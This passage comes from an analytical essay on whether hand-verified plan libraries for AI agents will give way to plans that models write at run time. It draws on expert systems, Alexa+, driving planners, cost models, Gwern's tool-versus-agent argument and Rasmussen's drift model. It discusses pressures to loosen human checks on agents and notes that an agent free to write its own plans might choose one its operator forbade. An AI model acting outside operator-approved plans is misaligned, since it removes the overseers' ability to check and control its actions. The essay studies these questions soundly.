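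These explanations mostly concern why the companies selling expert systems did badly, not whether their customers' rules survived. Harmon also described a second market, for what were called *business rules*. In the 2000s, banks and government agencies were taking procedures from their manuals, writing them as if-then rules and running them with an inference engine. The software came from the old expert-system vendors, which had spent the 1990s looking for something else to sell. Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had a team of 300 working on rules.

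A rules engine keeps business rules, such as a lender's criteria for credit eligibility, separate from the rest of a program, so staff can change a threshold without rewriting the application. ADTmag's *Business rules are back* (2002) reports that some of these products grew out of artificial intelligence. The early versions were complex, expensive to run and maintain, and hard for business staff to use. An analyst at the research firm Gartner blamed those faults for the technology's "near-death experience".

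According to BizRules' history, the French company ILOG started in 1987, released a rule engine in Lisp (the usual language of AI research) in 1988, and added versions in C++ in 1993 and Java in 1997. IBM bought ILOG in 2008. SAP had bought another rule-engine firm in 2007, and Oracle bought one in 2008. Neuron Data, a later expert-system company, ended up at Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring firm now called FICO, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a memoir by someone who worked with the 1980s vendors.

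FICO's *Isn’t the business rules hype just a re-labeling* identifies a real difference between business rules and the packages of the 1980s, though FICO has an obvious interest in denying that it sells a failed technology under a new name. Many of the older packages needed special workstations and languages that customers' staff didn't know, so they were hard to connect to a company's other systems. Business rules run on the computers a company already uses, and an ordinary program can use a small set of them to make a single decision.

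Nurminen and colleagues describe a similar pattern at Nokia, where developers in almost all projects automated less than they had first planned, cut back the advanced AI modules, and let conventional software take over. The researchers also found that expert-system modules were most useful as parts of larger systems. The exception was MATIAS, the loan program, which worked largely on its own.

MATIAS is also the closest of the eight to the refund shop's library. It had a few thousand if-then rules about Finnish farm loans, most of them based on existing bank and government documents. Like other large rule bases, it was hard to check and maintain, but it was the only deployed application in the group that used if-then rules successfully. Nurminen and colleagues concluded that such rules suit legal reasoning, including loan terms, better than engineering. Harmon made a similar point about business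 rules, that a procedure already in a rulebook is much easier to capture than an expert's judgement.

A refund policy falls on the favourable side of that line, because somebody has already decided that customers have 30 days and that refunds above $200 go to a clerk. Deciding what to offer the man whose lamp arrived after the wedding is closer to expert judgement, because no document settles it. The historical record therefore gives the shop more reason to expect that its ordinary plans will last than that it could ever write down everything its clerks know.

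People still write and approve the rules after absorption, so it isn't erosion, but it can make a library harder to inspect. If the shop's payment software starts to enforce the $200 limit and its order database enforces the 30 days, both rules may be safer than before, because the agent can't get around them. But a manager who wants to know everything the agent might do then has to check the payment software and the database as well as the library. The sequence of steps may also be lost, since a database rule can block a payment without specifying what should happen before or after it.

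### The comparison with the language-model boom

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, uses the history of expert systems to ask what will happen to language models. According to Senator, expert systems lost their reputation when people understood that they were brittle, handled uncertain information poorly, and cost a lot to build and maintain. They also couldn't learn as the world changed. Their techniques were then built into other software, for example as rule-processing features in Oracle's database software. Senator concludes that an AI technology is often most useful as one component of a larger application.

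The recent AI boom is much larger than the expert-systems boom. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. At the first conference of the American AI association, in 1980, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. At the 2025 conference, 264 had "large language model" or its abbreviation, up from two in 2023. Titles reflect researchers' interests rather than commercial use, but most companies were already using AI by then. Senator cites a figure of 78% for organisations using AI in at least one function, and a report that 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing.

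Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In *disillusionment*, a technology fails to meet inflated expectations and loses its funding, as expert systems did. In *realism*, enthusiasm fades slowly while people learn where the technology works. In *explosion*, the technology transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism and considers it far more likely than the other two.

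The comparison is a poor guide to the future of plan libraries, mainly because it pairs language models with expert systems as two technologies that each had a boom. In the refund shop, the model threatens to replace the older, hand-written library. Disillusionment with models would help the library survive, but realism about them would not necessarily do so, because a shop that adds a fallback or an open-ended step is already using a model as one component of a larger system. An operator could follow all of Senator's advice and still end up with an agent that acts on unchecked plans.

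The causes of the earlier bust also don't apply well to language models. These models get their knowledge from text, so experts don't have to supply it piece by piece. Senator notes that this knowledge is uncurated, may be wrong and is hard to examine. Those are serious faults if the operator wants to check the agent's plans, but they don't make the model laborious to extend in the way a rule base was. Senator wrote shortly after GPT-5's release in 2025, so the paper's assessment of what models can do is more than a year old.

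Senator observes that hand-written systems often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job, which helps explain why they had few defenders. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even an excellent diagnostic program didn't save much time. A plan library that only classifies refund requests and leaves the rest to a clerk has the same problem, which it could avoid by handling each refund from request to payment.

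### Voice assistants: from written intents to Alexa+

Expert systems did sometimes lose to a rival technology. In a comment on the Software Memories memoir, a former employee of Smarts, which diagnosed faults in computer networks, recalls competing with rule-based systems in the mid-1990s. The commenter says the best of them could process only a couple of network changes per second, which was far too slow, and that they gave absurd answers to problems just outside their knowledge. Smarts used what the commenter calls an entirely different technology, but its product was also specialised for a single task. No company in 1990 could buy a general program that wrote workable plans for whatever came up, so we can't learn from the history of expert systems what operators do when such a program is available.

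Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which went on sale in 2014, is a more recent test case. In the original design, a trained classifier assigned each spoken request to an *intent*, such as setting a timer, and picked out details such as "ten minutes". Hand-written code then carried out the request. Outside developers could add voice skills, small apps with their own intents, sample phrases and code. (They have little in common with the agent skills that Anthropic describes.) An intent worked much like a plan's trigger, and the code behind it like the plan's body. The checking was looser than in a proper hand-verified library. Amazon reviewed voice skills before publishing them, but a developer who ran the code on an outside server could change it afterwards.

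By 2019 Alexa had more than 100,000 voice skills, but people could still ask for things that no developer had thought of, and they often had to remember a skill's name and the right phrase to use it. Amazon demonstrated a new Alexa based on a language model in September 2023 but didn't launch the upgraded assistant, Alexa+, until February 2025.

Management problems seem to have caused some of the delay. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that privacy concerns and internal politics had kept the Alexa teams from using Anthropic's Claude. Amazon disputed this and called their information dated. For a later article, Fortune (2024) obtained internal documents from August to November 2024 that described concerns about latency, the wait before Alexa responds. Fixed code has an advantage here because once the classifier has recognised a request for a timer, the program only has to run a set routine.

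Much of the layer that performs the actions is still made of fixed parts. According to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, Alexa+ relies on groups of systems, programming interfaces and instructions, which Amazon calls experts, to organise the calls needed for an online task. *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026) describes how Alexa+ matches a request in ordinary language to a function the device already has. If someone describes the clothes in a washing machine, Alexa+ can choose a suitable programme from those the manufacturer designed and tested, rather than inventing one.

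Other tasks leave more to the model. Alexa+ can navigate the web to find and book a repair service, and nobody could check the exact steps for every website in advance. iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026) reports that Amazon is adding connections to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call tools. The article also describes a new wallet for voice purchases, so a wrong step may cost the customer money.

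*Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (Bonggolto, 2026) summarises planning documents seen by Business Insider about an unreleased Amazon agent called Moonraker. It would carry out several connected tasks from one request, whereas Alexa+ stops after one. Its graphics processors could cost more than $100 million in 2026, and people inside Amazon were debating whether to delay the project or scale it back. If the documents are accurate, the cost of running a model was slowing the move to longer generated plans even at one of the world's richest companies.

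Cost has also pushed some existing traffic back towards fixed responses. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) describes documents from late 2025 and early 2026, also obtained by Business Insider, in which Amazon planned to avoid unnecessary model use by caching answers and making more responses deterministic. The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) adds that Amazon was sending more requests to its own models and fewer to Anthropic's better but more expensive ones.

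The return of fixed responses in Alexa suggests that generation doesn't always replace stored procedures, even when it works. Stored procedures are a cheap way to serve common requests, and they save a lot of money for an operator with Alexa's traffic. But Amazon's purpose was to save money, which doesn't require anyone to check the stored responses, and a model may have produced them earlier. Their return is therefore weaker evidence for hand verification than for reuse.

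None of this has stopped the spread of Alexa+. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) announces that Amazon has built it into the core of every model in a new range of tablets. *プライム会員には追加料金なしの生成AI｢Alexa+｣日本上陸､アマゾンはなぜChatGPTと同じ月額3000円のAIを家庭に持ち込むのか* (石井, 2026) reports that Alexa+ arrived in Japan in November 2026, 21 months after the American launch, at no extra charge for Amazon Prime members. Amazon replaced the part of the old system that required people to anticipate what customers would say, but has been much slower to let a model choose long sequences of actions.

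### Driving software: from written planners to learned ones

Self-driving cars are a second case, with better measurements. Their software has to perceive the road, predict what other road users will do, and plan the car's path and speed. Engineers switched to neural networks for perception well before they stopped writing planners by hand. A hand-written planner differs slightly from a plan library because it calculates a path from formulas instead of looking up a stored procedure. But people can read and test the formulas before the car uses them, and they lose that ability when a neural network replaces the planner.

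One widely used formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, its desired speed v₀ and the gap s to the car in front:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b)).

Here s* is the gap the car should keep, s₀ is the smallest acceptable gap, T is a time margin, Δv is how fast the car is closing in, and a and b are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. An engineer can check the car's behaviour with a pocket calculator. At 10 metres per second behind a car going equally fast, with s₀ at 2 metres and T at 1.5 seconds, s* is 17 metres, and the car brakes if the gap is smaller.

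*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) describes the planner that won a 2023 contest held by the self-driving company Motional on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving. The planner finds the centre of the lane and generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, using the Intelligent Driver Model to control speed. It simulates each candidate for a few seconds, scores it for collisions, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. The planner scored 92 to 93 out of 100 when controlling a simulated car, compared with 76 to 77 for the Intelligent Driver Model alone.

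The contest also tested how well a planner could predict the path the human driver had taken, and the purely rule-based version scored only 42 on that test. The winning entry therefore added a small neural network that adjusted the predicted path beyond the first two seconds. This made the entry a hybrid, but hand-written rules still determined almost everything the simulated car did, so it is fair to call the driving result a victory for a rule-based planner.

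The rule-based planner kept its lead for about a year. In *PLUTO* (2024), Cheng, Chen and Chen reported the first learned planner to beat it in simulated driving on nuPlan, by a fraction of a point. Their planner used hand-written rules to score the network's candidate paths and choose among them. Without that step, it scored about 89, less than the rule-based planner. The network had become better at proposing paths, but it still needed the rules to reject some of them.

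Tesla replaced hand-written driving code in a product that customers were already using. According to the release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers widely in early 2024, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips took over city-street driving from more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. The older software continued to handle motorways for some months. This is an unusually clear case of outright replacement in a setting where mistakes can kill people.

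During a demonstration of version 12 of Tesla's driving software in August 2023, Elon Musk had to take over when the car began to drive through a red light. In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. The old code also made mistakes, so these incidents don't show that the network drives worse. But "stop at a red light" is a rule that anybody can write down, and a single network has no line of code that an engineer can read to confirm that the car will follow it.

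Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, took longer to rely on learning for its planner. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), its researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network to imitate human drivers and found that 30 million examples were not enough. Good driving includes few examples of recovering from small mistakes, so the network's errors build up. The researchers had to add artificial mistakes, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and penalise collisions directly. By December 2025 Waymo was describing a large learned model that generates the car's path together with signals for validating it. Waymo still checked the path separately before the car followed it, but that check may be partly learned, so it doesn't prove that hand-written rules survive there. That month Waymo also announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

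The difference between the companies makes sense given who can catch mistakes. Tesla sold version 12 as a system that a driver must supervise, while a Waymo car has no driver to take over. An operator whose agent sends refunds at night with no clerk checking them is in Waymo's position, so it has more reason to keep a check that doesn't depend on the model.

The carmaker and the robotaxi company both spent years collecting data and training networks for this one task. The refund shop could skip that, because a general model can already write a refund plan. But the shop would have no equivalent of nuPlan, which lets developers of driving software run a new planner through thousands of recorded scenes and count the collisions before it controls a car. If the shop retires its five plans without building a similar test, it has no good way to check whether the model's plans are better, and might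 discover that they are worse only after losing money.

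## What pushes operators toward plans written at run time

An operator with a good test can work out what each stored plan is worth. The fifth premise in the argument for erosion is that generating plans is now the cheaper way to handle requests at the edge of what the library covers. This is often true, but it depends heavily on how much a mistake costs the operator.

### The cost of leaving requests to clerks

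Consider a large retailer with a million refund requests a year, stored plans for 60% of them, and clerks for the other 400,000. All the amounts in this example are illustrative. A clerk spends ten minutes on a request at $30 an hour, which comes to $5. A model can write and carry out a plan for $0.25. Suppose one generated plan in 100 goes wrong in a way that neither a clerk nor a stored plan would have, and that such a mistake costs $75 on average. The expected harm adds $0.75, so a generated plan really costs $1. By leaving these requests to clerks, the retailer gives up

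400,000 · ($5 − $1) = $1.6 million a year.

That is its capability pressure in dollars. A retailer that refuses the requests saves the clerks' wages but loses future orders from annoyed customers. The loss could exceed $1.6 million, but managers may underestimate it because it doesn't appear in any accounts.

Generation stops being cheaper once mistakes become expensive. If L is the average cost of a mistake and the error rate stays at one in 100, the clerk is the better choice when

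0.01 · L > $5 − $0.25,

or when a mistake costs more than $475. A wrong refund for a $60 lamp costs far less than that. A payment to the wrong supplier could easily cost more, and the premise would then fail even for tasks that no stored plan covers.

Generation already serves much of the demand for answers about company data. Anthropic reports that its model Claude handles 95% of the company's business-analytics queries, at about 95% accuracy. It explains that restricting employees to a limited set of reports tends to leave out the many less common questions they want answered. If the accuracy figure holds across those queries, about one automated answer in 20 is wrong. It is hard to tell how much harm those errors do, because an employee who gets a plausible but wrong number may never find out.

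### How many plans are worth keeping

Once the retailer has a model for uncovered requests, it could let the model handle the others too and stop maintaining its plans. Let d be the amount a stored plan saves each time the agent uses it instead of generating one, including the expected harm from errors. Let m be the yearly upkeep of one plan. If the retailer gets V requests a year and frequency falls as 1/rank, the request type at rank k arrives V/(k·H) times a year, where H is about 9.79 for 10,000 types. Its plan is worth keeping as long as

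V·d / (k·H) ≥ m.

Solving for k gives the rank of the last plan worth keeping, which is also the number of plans in the library:

n = V·d / (H·m).

With a million requests a year and $500 of upkeep per plan, the results are:

| Saving per use (d) | Yearly uses a plan needs | Plans worth keeping (n) | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5,000 | 20 | 37% |
| $1 | 500 | 204 | 60% |
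| $10 | 50 | 2,043 | 84% |

Running a stored plan costs almost nothing, so d is about $1 and the retailer should keep 204 plans. These handle about 603,000 requests a year, which saves $603,000 for $102,000 of upkeep. Retiring the whole library would therefore leave the retailer about $500,000 a year worse off. Most of the benefit comes from the 20 most commonly used plans, which save $368,000 for $10,000 of upkeep. Operators therefore have a financial reason to add a fallback for rare requests but not to replace the library outright, at least while generated plans are no better than stored ones on common requests.

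Elastic, a search software company, similarly advises developers that a general command line is good enough while nobody knows what an agent will need to look up. It says a dedicated database tool becomes worthwhile when the agent keeps repeating structured queries.

If requests increase tenfold and nothing else changes, n also increases tenfold, which helps explain why Amazon planned to use more fixed answers in Alexa. By contrast, a shop with 100,000 requests a year would keep only 20 plans if each use saved $1.

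An existing plan may be worth keeping even when a new one wouldn't be worth writing. If a new plan takes $400 of work and lasts four years, it adds $100 a year to the $500 of upkeep, and only the 170 most common types justify one. The retailer would keep an existing plan for the type at rank 190, but it wouldn't replace that plan if a product change made it unusable, so the library can shrink without anyone proposing to abolish it.

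These numbers depend on the 1/rank curve. If frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5 instead, the retailer should keep only about 84 plans at d = $1, but they would cover 92% of requests, so a small library is not necessarily a sign of erosion. The formula also uses the same m for every plan, although plans interact and a large library may cost more per entry to maintain.

### Upkeep on both sides

Cheaper upkeep justifies a larger library. If m falls from $500 to $50, the retailer should keep 2,043 plans at d = $1 instead of 204. The models that make generation cheap can also draft stored plans and write tests for them, so m and d may fall together. If both fall by the same proportion, n doesn't change. But people still have to check hand-verified plans, which sets a minimum for m that doesn't apply to generation. The Australian pathologists' 77 seconds per rule suggests that this minimum can be quite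 low for simple corrections.

Agents that write plans at run time also need upkeep, as Anthropic's analytics system shows. Employees ask questions in ordinary language, and Claude writes queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude answered 21% of the questions correctly without skills and more than 95% with skills that described the company's workflows and business context. Somebody had to write down what the terms meant and which data to trust. According to i-SCOOP, giving the agent thousands of old queries to search instead improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

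The system also keeps something much like a plan library. A *semantic layer* is a set of definitions, written by people, of what each business measure means and how to calculate it. When an employee asks about "weekly active users", the layer supplies the approved calculation. One skill instructs Claude to try the semantic layer first and, if it doesn't cover the question, to consult about thirty reference files on the underlying tables. Anthropic has therefore built a library with a fallback generated at run time. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) attributes the system's accuracy to a semantic layer, skill files and an evaluation suite, all of which people have to maintain.

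According to CorralData, accuracy fell from 95% to 65% within a month when Anthropic neglected this maintenance. CorralData sells a service that promises to spare customers this work, so it has a reason to stress the point. If the figures are right, the share of wrong answers rose sevenfold, faster than any decay recorded for the hospital rules or for XCON.

An operator that retires its plans will therefore probably save less than its whole upkeep budget. The retailer spends $102,000 a year on its library, and maintaining guidance on refund policy, product codes and the delivery company's habits might cost half of that or more. But this isn't a reason for an operator that already has a fallback to keep its library, because the fallback needs the guidance anyway.

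Better models may need less guidance. dbt Labs, which makes software for preparing company data, tested whether recent models could build and maintain a data project without its skills. Over 22 runs, good runs differed from bad ones mainly in how the agent worked, and knowledge of dbt Labs' software made little difference. The tester spent an afternoon or two on the experiment and didn't consider it conclusive. The result fits Anthropic's expectation that skills recording a team's own way of working will last longest.

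### What falling prices change

Model prices are falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost four hundredths of a cent a question with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop.

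The decline is steepest, at about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a level of performance, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. It is faster for mathematics than for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

To see what this does to a library, we can split d into the extra cost of running the model and the extra harm from its mistakes:

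d = (g − s) + (e_g − e_s) · L.

Here g and s are the costs of generating a plan and running a stored one, e_g and e_s are the chances that each goes wrong, and L is again the cost of a mistake. Only the first term depends directly on model prices. For the retailer, that term is $0.25 of the $1.

After a 13-fold fall in price, the first term is about $0.02 and d is $0.77, so the number of plans worth keeping falls from 204 to 157. A fivefold fall would leave 163. Even a free model would leave 153, because generated plans would still cause an extra $0.75 of expected harm per use. Halving the gap in error rates, with no change in price, would shrink the library further, to 128 plans.

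If a mistake costs $5 instead of $75, d starts at $0.30 and the retailer should keep 61 plans. The same 13-fold fall in price cuts that number to 14. Falling prices should therefore erode libraries for summaries, searches and draft replies, where mistakes are cheap, much faster than libraries for payments.

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader of their article argues that finished work also requires retries, verification and perhaps a person's approval, and that its total cost will fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a test score. Another asks how much of the price decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. If subsidies account for much of it, an operator that retires its library could face higher prices later, when few of its staff remember how to write a plan.

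Operators also don't have to buy the cheapest model that reaches last year's standard. Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, gave models 201 questions about the data warehouse of ClickHouse, a database company. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 76.6% correctly at a cost of $52 for the whole set, or about 26 cents a question. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 percentage points lower and cost $1. The better model costs about 25 cents more per question and avoids 0.11 errors, so it is worth the money if a wrong answer costs more than

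$0.254 / 0.11 ≈ $2.31.

Most business decisions probably involve more than that. An operator that reasons this way will keep buying near the top of the range, so its error rate will fall but its bill per task may hardly fall. At $10 per wrong answer, Fable 5.1's errors cost $2.34 per question on average, nine times its running cost.

Stored definitions give much more accurate answers to the questions they cover. In a test by dbt Labs, accuracy approached or reached 100% for queries within a well-built semantic layer. The company recommends model-written SQL for one-off analyses and small datasets, and the semantic layer where accuracy is critical. dbt Labs sells a semantic layer, and its questions differed from the ClickHouse ones, so subtracting one error rate from the other would be misleading. Still, both results suggest that e_g − e_s was well above the retailer's assumed one in 100 for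 this kind of work in 2026.

### When hand-built structure holds a model back

So far, a stored plan has been at least as reliable as a generated one. If a newer model does better than the stored plan, d can be negative, and then the plan isn't worth keeping, no matter how little upkeep it needs or how often the agent uses it. Some operators believe they have reached this point with other kinds of hand-built structure.

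Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, used an internal agent called d0 to answer employees' questions by writing SQL. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* describes how Vercel's engineers had given d0 17 specialised tools for jobs such as finding the right tables and checking the syntax. The engineers had to add a patch for every unusual case and readjust the structure whenever they changed the model. They replaced nearly all of it with two tools, one that ran any command the model wrote and one that ran SQL.

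| | With 17 tools | With 2 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens (chunks of text) | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

Five queries are too few to establish that accuracy improved, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would answer all five correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The savings in time and tokens are more convincing, though one query inflated the old agent's averages. The old agent spent 724 seconds and 100 steps on it before failing, while the new one answered it in 141 seconds.

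Most of the 17 tools weren't plans, but Vercel says it also stopped writing a separate function for each business measure, and those functions were much closer to stored plans. The new agent can only read the company's database, so it can give a wrong answer but can't change a record or pay anybody. That keeps L low and makes this an easy place to give up stored procedures. Vercel also kept its semantic layer. Qu warns that the same design would just produce wrong queries faster if the data were badly documented.

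Other companies have reported gains from removing structure. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* reports that the cost of summarising a sales call fell from $1.00 to about $0.25 after engineers replaced most of the custom tools. GitHub cut the default tools in its coding assistant from 40 to 13, and success rates on coding benchmarks rose by two to five percentage points. GitHub explained that having too many tools hinders the model. That explanation supports showing the model fewer options at a time, which a plan library already does.

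Vendors can remove a step on their customers' behalf. *Improved SQL generation in Cortex Agents* (2026), from the data company Snowflake, announces that its agents now write SQL themselves instead of passing each question to a separate service, and that answers are faster and more accurate. Customers didn't have to change any settings, and their curated definitions stayed in use. Models wrote the SQL both before and after the change, so it didn't erode a hand-verified plan library. But an operator that had tested the old arrangement would have been running a different one after the change, even though its configuration file was the same.

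Some evidence points the other way. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared agents that answered questions about software projects on GitHub. One queried a database with SQL. Another searched the same data as files with bash, a standard command-line language. A third had only basic tools for searching and reading files. In the first round, the SQL agent got every question right for $0.51, the bash agent got 52.7% right for $3.34, and the agent with basic file tools got 63% right for $3.89. The bash agent wrote sophisticated commands, but they didn't help it find the right answers.

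The gap narrowed after the testers and Vercel fixed slow software, a data-loading error and five faulty questions or reference answers. An agent with both bash and a database was the most reliable because it checked its SQL results by searching the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as an agent with SQL alone. This fits Vercel's experience, since the slimmed-down d0 used bash to read documentation but still ran its queries in SQL.

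None of Goyal's agents used stored plans, so the experiment shows the value of a well-designed tool but offers little evidence on whether people should set the order of steps in advance. To find out, an operator has to run the stored plan and a generated one on the same cases. The retailer might find that the generated plans do better on damaged goods and worse on gift returns, and so retire the stored plan for damaged goods but keep the one for gift returns.

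Forrester's *The Flowchart Is Dead* gives a reason to expect more such retirements. The research firm argues that companies built fixed flowcharts around language models because the models reasoned poorly and couldn't recover from mistakes. As models improve at both, the flowcharts become less useful. Forrester sees this shift mainly in coding, research and some computer use, where results are easier to verify, and expects it to be slower in areas such as finance and customer service. A coding agent can run its tests and try again, but an agent that has refunded the wrong customer may get no similar signal that it made a mistake.

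### Rivals without the restriction

An operator might accept the cost of its restriction until a competitor drops its own. The competitor's move matters more when the agent's work makes up a larger share of what the customer buys. The retailer gives up $1.6 million on a million requests, or $1.60 per request. If one order in ten leads to a request, that is 16 cents per order, about a quarter of one percent of the price of a $60 lamp. Few customers would switch shops over that difference, though faster answers might matter more to them.

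Competition is much stronger when the agent is the product, as with the "personal AI" systems Forrester mentions, such as OpenClaw and Perplexity Computer. A person who installs a general assistant expects it to handle whatever comes up, on websites its developer has never seen. No list of common requests would cover enough of that demand, so a developer that insisted on hand-verified plans would be selling something closer to the old Alexa.

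Erosion can then spread even if no operator removes its library. Suppose unrestricted agents start with 20% of a market and their customer base grows by 20% a year, while restricted agents keep the customers they have. After five years, the unrestricted agents hold 38% of the market (0.2·1.2⁵ / (0.8 + 0.2·1.2⁵)).

Gwern makes a more general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* only supplies information for people to act on, as a map program does when it suggests a route, while an *agent AI* acts by itself. Some writers on AI risk had proposed building only tools, so that people would stay in control. Gwern expects this to be unstable because agents would be both more economically competitive and more intelligent.

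The economic part of Gwern's argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. Gwern adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In chess played by humans and computers together, human choices among the computer's suggestions used to improve play, but around 2007 human mistakes began to lose games.

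On intelligence, Gwern points out that an agent can do everything a tool can, because it can limit itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well. An agent can also choose which data to collect or which experiment to run, and so learn things that a fixed set of records would never show. Experts' records leave out the disasters that experts avoid, the same gap Waymo's researchers found when they trained a network on good driving.

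Unlike a tool AI, an agent with a plan library acts without waiting for a person. People therefore limit its speed, as Amdahl's law describes, only on requests the library doesn't cover. Suppose the retailer's stored plans handle 60% of requests in ten seconds each, and its clerks answer the other 40% in ten minutes each. The average wait is 0.6·10 + 0.4·600 = 246 seconds, and 240 of those come from the clerks. Speed is a strong reason to add a fallback that writes plans at run time for the uncovered requests, but hardly any reason to retire the stored plans.

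Gwern's argument from intelligence applies more directly. An agent that may write its own plans can still choose a stored one whenever that is better, so it should never do worse than an agent limited to the library. But it has to recognise when the stored plan is better. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 102 block-stacking puzzles in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempt the puzzles in two ways. In one, it wrote a complete plan and started afresh whenever a checker rejected the result. In the other, it moved one block at a time in a simulator and could start again or give up.

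The step-by-step version solved 68 puzzles and the other version solved 65, but the step-by-step version used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. It also gave up on six puzzles as unsolvable, four of which the other version solved. Letting the model stop early did harm because it misjudged when to stop. A conventional planning program solved 87 puzzles with no language model at all. The researchers picked a small model to save money, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do, and the objection should gradually weaken as models' judgement improves. Even then, an agent that can always find the most effective plan might pick one that its operator would have forbidden.

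Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Gwern also lists a contrary argument by Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. A library can be narrow in Drexler's sense and still act autonomously. A trading program, for example, can place thousands of orders without human approval while a separate program limits their size. Competition puts the most pressure on operators to drop restrictions that are slow or expensive, and stored plans for common requests are fast and inexpensive to use.

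### Drift toward the safety boundary

Hand-verified plan libraries can erode without an operator deciding to abandon them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models how organisations become less safe through many small, sensible adjustments. The model came out of decades of industrial safety research at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

Rasmussen pictures work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push activity away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by looking for easier methods. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules, and the two pressures make these variations drift toward the limit of safe performance.

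Backup defences can hide this movement. When several protections guard against the same accident, breaking one has no visible effect, so people learn they can do without it. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. He cited court reports on disasters such as Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. In the ferry case, people in separate departments had each made reasonable savings without seeing what the others were doing.

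A plan library with a payment limit has two such defences. Suppose the retailer approves 20 new plans a year, one of which would cause serious harm. Reviewers catch 90% of harmful plans, and the limits in the payment tool independently stop 90% of the rest. A harmful plan then gets past both about once in 100 years. If the reviewers start to approve plans without reading them, one gets through about once in ten years. But there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that the first three years pass without an accident, and the manager would then probably conclude that the reviews had been a waste of time.

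Rasmussen thought that wider safety margins often fail because people adapt and use them up. If the retailer lowered the refund limit from $200 to $100, staff might split larger refunds into two. Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but only while they continue. He was more hopeful about making the boundary visible to the people working near it. For a plan library, that could mean a weekly count of payments made under plans that nobody had checked.

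*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned this account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift under various conditions. The simulation shows that the pressures in the account are enough to produce the drift. It can't show how often real organisations drift, because its builders put those pressures in. Rasmussen's own examples can't show this either, because they come largely from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that faced the same pressure and kept their defences.

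The model also depends on people having some freedom in how they follow rules. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, often for good reasons. A program that runs only approved plans has no such freedom, even when the workload is heavy. Someone with the right permissions has to change the program or the library, which normally leaves a record. Drift therefore describes a gradual weakening of review much better than it describes outright replacement, which takes a deliberate engineering project. A manager can go from spending an hour on each plan in January to 15 seconds by December without the change being visible, because the log shows the same approval either way.

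## What deployed agents run on in 2025 and 2026

To study how far plan libraries have eroded, outsiders can ask developers how they build their agents and examine the public collections of skills that agents load. They can't tell the extent of the erosion from approval logs.

### Approved outlines with open steps

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Their main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm) with automatic tests on its changes. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68%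 said fewer than 10 and 47% said fewer than five.

Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations give up capability to keep their agents controllable and reliable. If they are right, capability pressure exists and most operators are resisting it.

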